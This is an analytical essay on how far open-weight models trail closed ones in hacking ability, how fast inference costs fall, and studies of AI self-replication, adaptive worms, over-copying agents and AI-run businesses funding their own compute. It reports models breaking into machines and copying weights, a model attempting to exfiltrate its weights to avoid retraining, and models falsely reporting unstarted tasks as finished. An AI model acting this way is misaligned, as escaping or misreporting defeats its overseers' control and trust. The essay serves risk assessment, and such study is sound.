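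A general index can mislead about a particular danger. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released. The British and American governments tested its hacking ability in July 2026 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). This gap in scores doesn't convert directly into months, but it is much larger than a three-month lag would suggest.

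The table lists the main estimates, including one from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the latest from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| What was measured | Source | Period or best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
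| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 edition | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights out in November 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

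In July, AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring. By December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of the best closed models from June. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and it refused none of the tasks.

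On one of these networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, so the result doesn't show that Kimi is the better model. Martin puts the cost of a successful attack at about $42. If the true rate is 30% and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on average. Nine attempts would cost about $378 and give a 96% chance of at least one success, provided the target did not react to the failures.

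Neither model could complete Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. GPT-6 Astra was already in use in October 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model should complete it between February and May 2027. This forecast assumes that somebody will train such a model and publish it. Few companies publish models this capable, and the date could move by months if one of them changed its policy. Without the Chinese models, Raschka's lag for 3 December would have been closer to six months than three.

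Models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to match the leading ones. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Once one of these small models has a dangerous capability, people can use it without renting cloud computing.

### Paying more to shorten the wait

Someone who needs only a few tasks done may not have to wait the full lag, because a larger token budget can partly make up for an older model. At Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months, closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do. In AISI's hacking tests, giving a model 20 times as many tokens let it complete tasks about seven times as long. If task length grows as a fixed power of the token budget, that power is log 7 / log 20, or 0.65. The open model would then need about 2.3 times as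 many tokens, or 1.74^(1/0.65), to match the closed one.

This calculation is probably too favorable to the attacker. It combines two different tests, and AISI's sevenfold gain came from the best models, while weaker ones seem to gain less. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, and more tokens might not have helped. Ord, drawing on Villalobos and Atkinson, notes that such gains often level off after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude. Users of the closed model can also increase their budgets, so the open model may never catch up, though it doesn't need to if the attacker's task has a fixed difficulty.

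Ord points out that having to spend more on each task changes the value of model weights in two opposite ways. Free weights become less attractive to anyone who wants to use a model on a large scale, because even a thief has to pay the running costs. But someone who wants answers to only a few hard questions can afford those costs, and more models become dangerous in that person's hands because weaker ones can now reach the required level.

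How much a high running cost protects people depends on how many times an actor needs the task done. Suppose a useful answer costs $1 with ordinary use of a model and $100 with a hundred times as much inference. A fraudster who needs a million answers would pay $100 million instead of $1 million. Someone who needs 20 answers would pay $2,000 instead of $20, which is unlikely to stop them.

### A thirteenfold fall in cost each year

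High running costs also fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

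At that 13-fold yearly rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. But the rate varies widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. The table shows what the same $10,000 task would cost at several of these rates.

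| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | $3,096 | $959 |
| Performance levels already two years old | 4.7-fold | $2,128 | $453 |
| Games, slowest estimate | 7-fold | $1,429 | $204 |
| Epoch AI's average | 13-fold | $769 | $59 |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | $408 | $17 |

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Projecting the early rate several years ahead will therefore give a cost that is much too low.

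The time until an actor can afford a task is

years until affordable = log(cost now / budget) / log(yearly fall)

An actor with $500 would have to wait about 14 months (log 20 / log 13 = 1.17 years) for the $10,000 task to become affordable, with prices falling 13-fold a year. That is well beyond the open-weight lag, so the actor would get the weights before being able to afford the task. An actor with $5,000 would wait only about three months for the price to fall, which is less than the wait for open weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy cost only $168, so most attackers would be waiting for the weights rather than for a lower price.

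Someone who depends on open weights may have to wait longer than fourteen months, because the cheapest model at a given level may be a closed one with its safeguards in place. The 13-fold rate also doesn't apply to someone who keeps running the same model, because much of the fall in cost comes from switching to a better or smaller one, as when Luna did the work of o3. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of AI has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If that compares rates of exponential decline, computing gets only about 1.5 times cheaper a year. A thief running the same stolen weights would then still pay about $4,250 after two years, or less if the software for running the model improved.

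### Why dangerous tasks may not follow the trend

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold figure on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. None measures a dangerous task, and all have answers that are easy to mark. A reader of the summary article objected that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. Some harms also require laboratory equipment, and cheaper tokens do not lower its price or give an inexperienced person the skill to use it.

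The cost of hacking could also fall faster than the cost of completing the benchmarks. As in mathematics, an attacker can often tell whether an attempt has worked. A typical break-in at Zero Energy cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect hacking costs to fall more slowly than benchmark costs. An analyst would need repeated cost measurements on a similar task before applying any yearly rate to weapons or persuasion.

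### More actors, and leaders who stay ahead

Training a model to a given level of performance also becomes cheaper over time, as chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

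Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford to train a model to any given level. The *performance effect* is that everyone's existing budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

As an invented example, suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion now and that training efficiency triples every year. A company with $100 million could train one after 2.1 years, and a group with $1 million could after 6.3 years. When the company reached that point, a lab with $1 billion would still be able to spend ten times as much, and could train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

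In the model, actors can use only the AI systems they train themselves, which is not true once a developer publishes its weights. If the company with $100 million published its weights, the small group would have the ability four years earlier and would pay only to run the system. The access effect alone therefore overestimates the delay.

The leading labs may not always be the first to develop a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar biological tools could become dangerous without a huge budget. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that a startup or university group could also be the first to find a much better algorithm for human-level AI.

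### Whether the head start makes anyone safer

AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers could offer tools that detect attacks that use weaker models. Even if their models stopped improving, these developers could still run more copies than an attacker could, or run them faster.

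Byrnes considers a broader form of this argument, that small, careless actors matter less than the balance of power between them and large, responsible ones, who will always have stronger AI. He replies that the large actors may not use their advantage to make the world safer. They may fail to coordinate, they may not try, or the attacker's task may be easier than the defender's. He compares this with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned. If nobody uses the stronger AI for defence, its existence doesn't reduce the danger from a weaker model that is good enough to cause a pandemic.

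The lead helps defenders more against some harms than others. Defenders can fix a software flaw and send the repair to everyone who uses the program. A poison may have no such remedy, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest for biological and chemical weapons. But he was writing about AI that can do original science at the highest human level, so his argument applies less directly to a weaker model that relies on known methods.

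In hacking, the dispute is mostly about whether defenders can adapt as fast as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

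An analyst can compare the lag with the time that defenders need. Suppose open models are five months behind, 60% of hospitals install a repair within three months, and the other 40% take a year (these figures are also invented). When the open model arrives, 40% of hospitals are still exposed and will be for another seven months. This assumes that defenders start work on the first day. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover every dangerous ability when a model is new, and a test with too small a token budget can miss one. If developers took three months to notice the ability, defenders would have only two months before the open model arrived, and even the faster hospitals might not finish in time.

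## Whether an AI can copy itself onto other machines

An AI acting alone has to do the work that a person with rented machines would otherwise do for it. Researchers have tested the technical part of this work since 2025, and several models can now reach another computer, install what a model needs and leave a working copy running there. In most of these tests, the researchers told the AI to copy itself. The successes were on machines that the researchers had handed over or deliberately left open to attack.

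### What counts as a copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as an AI system creating, on its own, a running and separate copy with the same functions, on a machine it has access to. A complete test has five steps:

1. The AI gets access to another machine.
2. It installs the software that the model needs.
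3. It transfers the weights there or downloads them.
4. It starts the model and the agent program, and checks that the copy responds.
5. The copy does the same on a further machine.

A test that ends with step 3 shows only that the AI can move files, while one that ends with step 4 shows that it can make a single copy. The copies can't keep multiplying without the original unless they can also complete step 5.

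The copy must also keep working if the original stops. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models for this reason. If an agent uses a closed model over the internet, copying the agent program doesn't copy the model, and every copy stops when the company running the model turns off its server. The forum post *personality self replicators* describes agents of this kind, whose character and memory fit in about 50 kilobytes of text. They can copy themselves almost instantly but still depend on whoever runs the model.

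The studies differ most in step 1. An AI that rents a machine lawfully needs an account, money and sometimes proof of identity, but then it has full control for as long as it pays. If the tester hands over a machine, the test measures only the later steps. An AI that breaks into a machine pays nothing, but it has to find one with both a weakness and enough memory, and the owner may remove it at any time. The argument about rented cloud computing depends on the AI being able to rent a machine, which researchers have tested least.

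### Testing the parts and testing the whole

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. It tests them separately, using 20 groups of tasks and simulated outside services such as cloud companies. The best of the seven models tested had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

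The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and choosing suitable machines. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running, get weights past realistic security, and pass identity checks. They also sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to ability, such as reporting that they had finished a task they had not started, or refusing to continue after noticing that the setting was simulated.

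A 50% chance of success within ten attempts is a low bar, since a model that succeeds in 6.7% of single attempts reaches it (1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 50%). If replication took five steps, each with a 50% chance of success within ten attempts, the model would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). AISI therefore concludes only that a model that fails some of the benchmark's tasks probably can't replicate, since one that passes them all might still fail to put them together.

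Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They gave each of 32 AI systems access to a target machine, simulated on the same physical server, and ten attempts to copy itself there. Eleven succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten trials. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 45% for the smaller model and as low as 35% for the larger one. Still, the study shows that models from 2024, some small enough to run on a personal computer, could install and start themselves on a machine that someone had prepared for them.

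### From 6% to 81% within a year

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, also tested whether agents could break into the machine they were copying a model to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the address of a web application with one planted flaw, which led to login details for the machine behind it. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine and set up a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

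The paper's step-by-step counts show where the improvement came from. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Copy responded | Success after taking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
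| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 57% |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so nearly all of the rise from 6% to 81% came from improvement at installing and running a model after the break-in. The last column is also the best available guide to how these models would do on a rented machine, because it covers only what happens once the AI has control. On that measure, Qwen3.6-27B succeeds more than half the time, and anyone can download it and run it on one A100 chip.

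The Claude and GPT models, however, had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. If this happened outside a laboratory, Qwen, a weaker model, would have to make the next copy. It succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the same target.

Refusals also affect the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Opus 4.6. Leaving out refusals makes sense for an open-weight model, since its users can train them away. For a hosted model, the rate over all runs is closer to what an ordinary customer would see.

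Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). The researchers started the second and third rounds from saved successes, so they didn't need an unbroken chain. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies, from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start and no further help.

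### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a new attack for each machine. They ran it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, for seven days each time, without intervening.

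On average, the worm took over 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The preprint reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of 33. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws the worm identified.

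Most machines in an ordinary office can't run a large language model. On machines without a suitable chip, the worm installed only its agent program, which sent requests to infected machines that had one. At the start, computers outside the network processed these requests, standing in for earlier victims. Some of the 20.4 copies were therefore not independent in Pan's sense. But the group had no central server that a defender could switch off, and if one machine with a chip went down, the others took over its work.

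Guan and colleagues also gave the model a lot of help before the test began, by writing an elaborate control program that broke the attack into stages, checked the model's progress and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software to detect or block attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Network owners can still stop the worm by separating parts of the network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and repairing flaws.

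### Television boxes and other household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) argued that small models may be months away from spreading outside data centres, across cheap household devices, which are often badly secured. The paper combines several experiments, and it is easy to read more into the combination than any one of them supports.

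In one experiment, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. At that speed, a million tokens would take about 30 days.

In another test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread through eight cloud computers set up to imitate such devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rather than itself. None of the smaller models in the test could complete the whole sequence.

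A third experiment tested only installation. A 9-billion-parameter model got a small model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When later attempts could read notes left by earlier ones, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The weights never changed, so a population of copies can improve this way without training. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because the 9-billion-parameter model did not ask useful questions.

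Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That result came from a simplified test in which the researchers had removed some of the security, and the forecast is that real replicators may be possible soon after small models pass it. News reports overstated this forecast. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* says that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026.

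### Copying without an instruction

All these tests measure whether an AI can replicate when told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do it unprompted during an ordinary job. Each agent ran a service on a cluster of machines and had to keep it fast as demand rose, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. The researchers counted how often it started more copies than the job required.

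Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed the task in all ten trials, but Qwen made too many copies every time, 66 in total, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the requirement. The success rate alone does not show this difference. More than half of the 21 models tested had a marked tendency to make too many copies.

Their term for this, "uncontrolled self-replication", is rather strong. The agents had permission to add copies, and the cluster's own management software did the copying when they asked. An agent that starts six copies where two would do wastes money, but that is very different from escaping to someone else's computer. The researchers suggest that threats to an agent's survival may lead it to copy itself more. Yet when they added a shutdown threat to this task for four of the models, none copied itself in more trials than before, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell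 from 90% to 30%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a risk report from the same laboratory in Shanghai, added a scenario in which agents face repeated threats of termination. It covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it only considered models available by the end of January, so it leaves out Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's test. Combining the inclination to copy itself from one of these studies with the ability from the other would describe an AI that nobody has tested.

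Some evidence suggests that AI models may try to copy themselves under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials. They also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

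### How to read a replication result

The next table compares the conditions behind the main results.

| Study | Told to replicate? | Access to the machine | What ran there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, in parts | Varied by task, often simulated | Varied by task | Best model passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Given by the testers | The same model | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
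| Zhang and colleagues | No | Already part of the job | More copies of the agent's own service | Too many copies in 0% to 100% of trials |
| Air and colleagues | Yes | Break-in through a planted flaw | Qwen models | 0% to 81% of runs |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | Break-in through planted flaws | Agent program, with the model where it fitted | 20.4 of 33 machines |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes | No login required | A small Llama model | All eight devices in four of five trials |

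A test that instructs an AI to copy itself is realistic if a criminal releases the AI, because the criminal will give that instruction. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes several specialists who consider criminal use the more likely danger. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called Palisade's system "more a worm with a planner attached". The test does not show whether an AI acting on its own would try to copy itself.

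Critics have mostly objected that the target machines were too easy to break into. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Nolan reports a similar complaint about Anthropic's study from Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, who pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

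The criticism is right about what the tests leave out. Air and colleagues concede most of it, acknowledging that their targets had no defensive layers, that real web applications rarely expose login details in this way, and that the agents didn't have to search for a victim. But the criticism applies less to the installation results, which don't depend on how the AI got in. It doesn't apply to an AI that rents its machine, because a paying customer has no defences to get past. Models have since broken into much better protected networks, including AISI's Zero Energy, though nobody was defending that network during the attack.

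An analyst also has to check how long the copy lasted. Pan and colleagues, like Air and colleagues, counted a success as soon as the new model answered a query. That shows the installation worked, but not that the copy would still be there the next day. The worm ran for a week, but nobody was trying to remove it.

Developers' safety reports may not fill these gaps. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that can't delay a release.

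### Large files and small models

Jeff Watkins, an AI specialist quoted by Live Science, objects that copying a large language model is very different from copying a small computer worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, and he doubts that anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could find the hardware to run on.

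How much this matters depends on the size of the model. The table gives transfer times for three sizes over a fast data-centre connection of one gigabit a second and a home connection that can send 20 megabits a second.

| Model | Size of file | Data centre | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade copied it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
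| 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 5.6 hours | 12 days |

Nolan says some of the largest closed models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The weights of such a model would fill at least 32 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter, so Watkins's objection holds for them. The objection is much weaker for Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues note that companies working with AI routinely move files the size of its weights. They also note that each of their replications took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site, so no large file passed between the two machines.

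Zhou and Freeman answer the sceptics by pointing out that the smallest models need neither a large transfer nor a data centre. The kind of worm they describe would still leave traces. 华尔街见闻 mentions that an internet provider could notice a television box moving several gigabytes, but such boxes receive that much video every day, so only sending that much would look odd.

A worm made of small models would also have little computing power. The same article describes a past network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and routers. Two million such devices, in groups of fifteen, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100s. Anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $110 an hour at the October price of $2.74 each. The hijacked devices would be much harder to switch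 off, but they would make the AI no more capable than the rented H100s would.

### Whether the copies would multiply

Spread depends on how many new working copies each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, R, for diseases:

R = suitable machines found × chance of success on each

If R stays below 1, the worm dies out. With R at 0.5, 100 initial copies would lead to about 200 in total. With R at 2, the tenth generation alone would contain about 100,000 copies.

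Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, so each copy would have to find at least three suitable machines to replace itself, and more for the number of copies to grow. Ten undetected days would allow at least 240 attempts of an hour each, so a copy would run out of suitable machines before it ran out of time. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with the right chips and an exploitable weakness, but they did not test this. If one reachable machine in 10,000 were suitable (an invented figure), a copy would have to examine more than 30,000 to replace itself.

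Household devices are far more numerous, but the spread would be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every four days and nothing slowed the spread, a single infection would reach two million devices in 12 weeks. That would give manufacturers and internet providers time to respond, although many cheap devices never receive a security update.

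### What a copy still lacks

A copy of an AI on a rented machine stops when the money runs out. A hacked machine costs nothing to rent, but its owner can remove the copy by reinstalling the software or stop it by unplugging the machine. Copies on other machines can infect a cleaned machine again if its owner hasn't fixed the security flaw that let the AI in. This fails if all the copies rely on the same flaw and the owners fix it.

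Replication doesn't make the AI more capable. The copy has the same weights as the original, or worse ones if a closed model has had to install an open model instead. Any gain has to come from the extra computing power, used in the ways people already use rented machines, and the amount is modest at first. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour. An AI that took over 100 machines with one such chip each would gain computing power worth $2,400 to $4,800 a day for as long as nobody noticed.

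## Whether an AI could pay for its own computing power

An AI acting alone has to earn at least the rent to keep a copy of itself running on a rented machine. To spread, it must also save enough to set up the next copy. Leading models have made a profit in simulations and, with a lot of human help, in a small shop inside an office. When they had to find their own customers, they lost money.

### A budget for one copy

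Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and setting up a new copy costs s dollars. If the copies spend all their profit on new copies, their number grows each day by

growth per day = (r − c) / s

If a copy of an AI earns $30 a day and rents one A100 chip at $1 an hour, or $24 a day, it has $6 left. If a new copy costs $300, the daily profit of fifty copies pays for one more. The population therefore grows by 2% a day and doubles every 35 days, so one copy would become about 1,400 in a year.

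If each copy earned only $20 a day, the population would shrink faster than the formula suggests. The formula gives a fall of 1.3% a day, but it assumes the AI gets its set-up costs back whenever it closes a copy. If the copies have no savings and pay each day's rent from the previous day's earnings, 100 copies earn $2,000, enough to keep 83 running. At that rate, the population halves in about four days.

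| Earned per day | Rent per day | Set-up cost | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $24 | $300 | 5.3% | 13 days |
| $30 | $24 | $300 | 2.0% | 35 days |
| $30 | $24 | $526 | 1.1% | 61 days |
| $30 | $48 | $300 | Shrinks | None |
| $20 | $24 | $300 | Shrinks | None |

The third row accounts for failed installations. Once Qwen3.6-27B controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 57% of the time. At that rate, if each attempt costs $300, each success costs $526. In the fourth row, the A100 costs $2 an hour, the top of the range that Air and colleagues gave, and the scheme fails.

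In the $30 example, a copy of the AI takes 50 days to earn back its set-up cost. If a provider closes the copy's account before then, the AI loses money on that copy.

Earnings are the hardest part of the budget to estimate. They depend on how many jobs a copy attempts in a day, how often customers pay, how much they pay, and how much goes to advertising, fees and refunds. They also depend on the number of copies, because copies compete for customers. Multiplying the first copy's income by a thousand would therefore overstate what a thousand copies would earn. If every doubling of the population cut earnings per copy by 10%, a population that started at 2% growth would slow to 1% after one doubling and 0.1% after two, then stop growing.

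### Simulated shops and real ones

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and sellers who try to cheat it. The table shows final balances averaged over five runs. The estimate for a strong human strategy is from Andon Labs, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

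| Operator | Balance after a year | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | about $171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $8,314 | $21 |

The last column is not directly comparable with a day's rent. A run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which an agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce in two to three and a half weeks. One copy of the agent could therefore run at least 15 machines at once, if it could get them. But *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the models' instructions set a charge of $100 per million output tokens, or $6,000 to $10,000 a run. The balances may therefore already include a large bill for computing, and subtracting rent could count that cost twice.

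The simulation also supplies customers, which a real business has to find. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, selling things like personalised Christmas products and funeral programmes. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help.

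| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing, so the ranking is almost no evidence of an ability to earn money. The 15 businesses lost an average of $183, or about $57 a day. They ran for only three days, and there was no human group for comparison. The rules also banned unsolicited sales messages, and GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, though an outlaw AI might accept them. But Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and payment services, which such an AI would have to obtain for itself, and AISI found that models had trouble passing identity checks.

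Longer tests have gone better only where customers were easy to find. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its own office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude lost money and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. In the second phase, which added shops in New York and London, Anthropic used newer models and better tools and largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal errors and manipulation by customers remained a problem. Anthropic's staff were ready customers, and humans kept redesigning the system when it failed.

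Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has to attract the public. Its AI manager, Luna, started with $100,000 in spring 2026 and had $60,000 left by September, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Part of the problem is the expense of a physical shop. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that rent is $7,500 a month and that Luna estimates the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. These businesses also depend on paid human staff for physical work, although Fortune (2026) describes an agent that advertised a barista's job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers itself.

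Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. An online business would avoid the café's rent and most of its wages, but it would still have to pay for tokens.

### Freelance work

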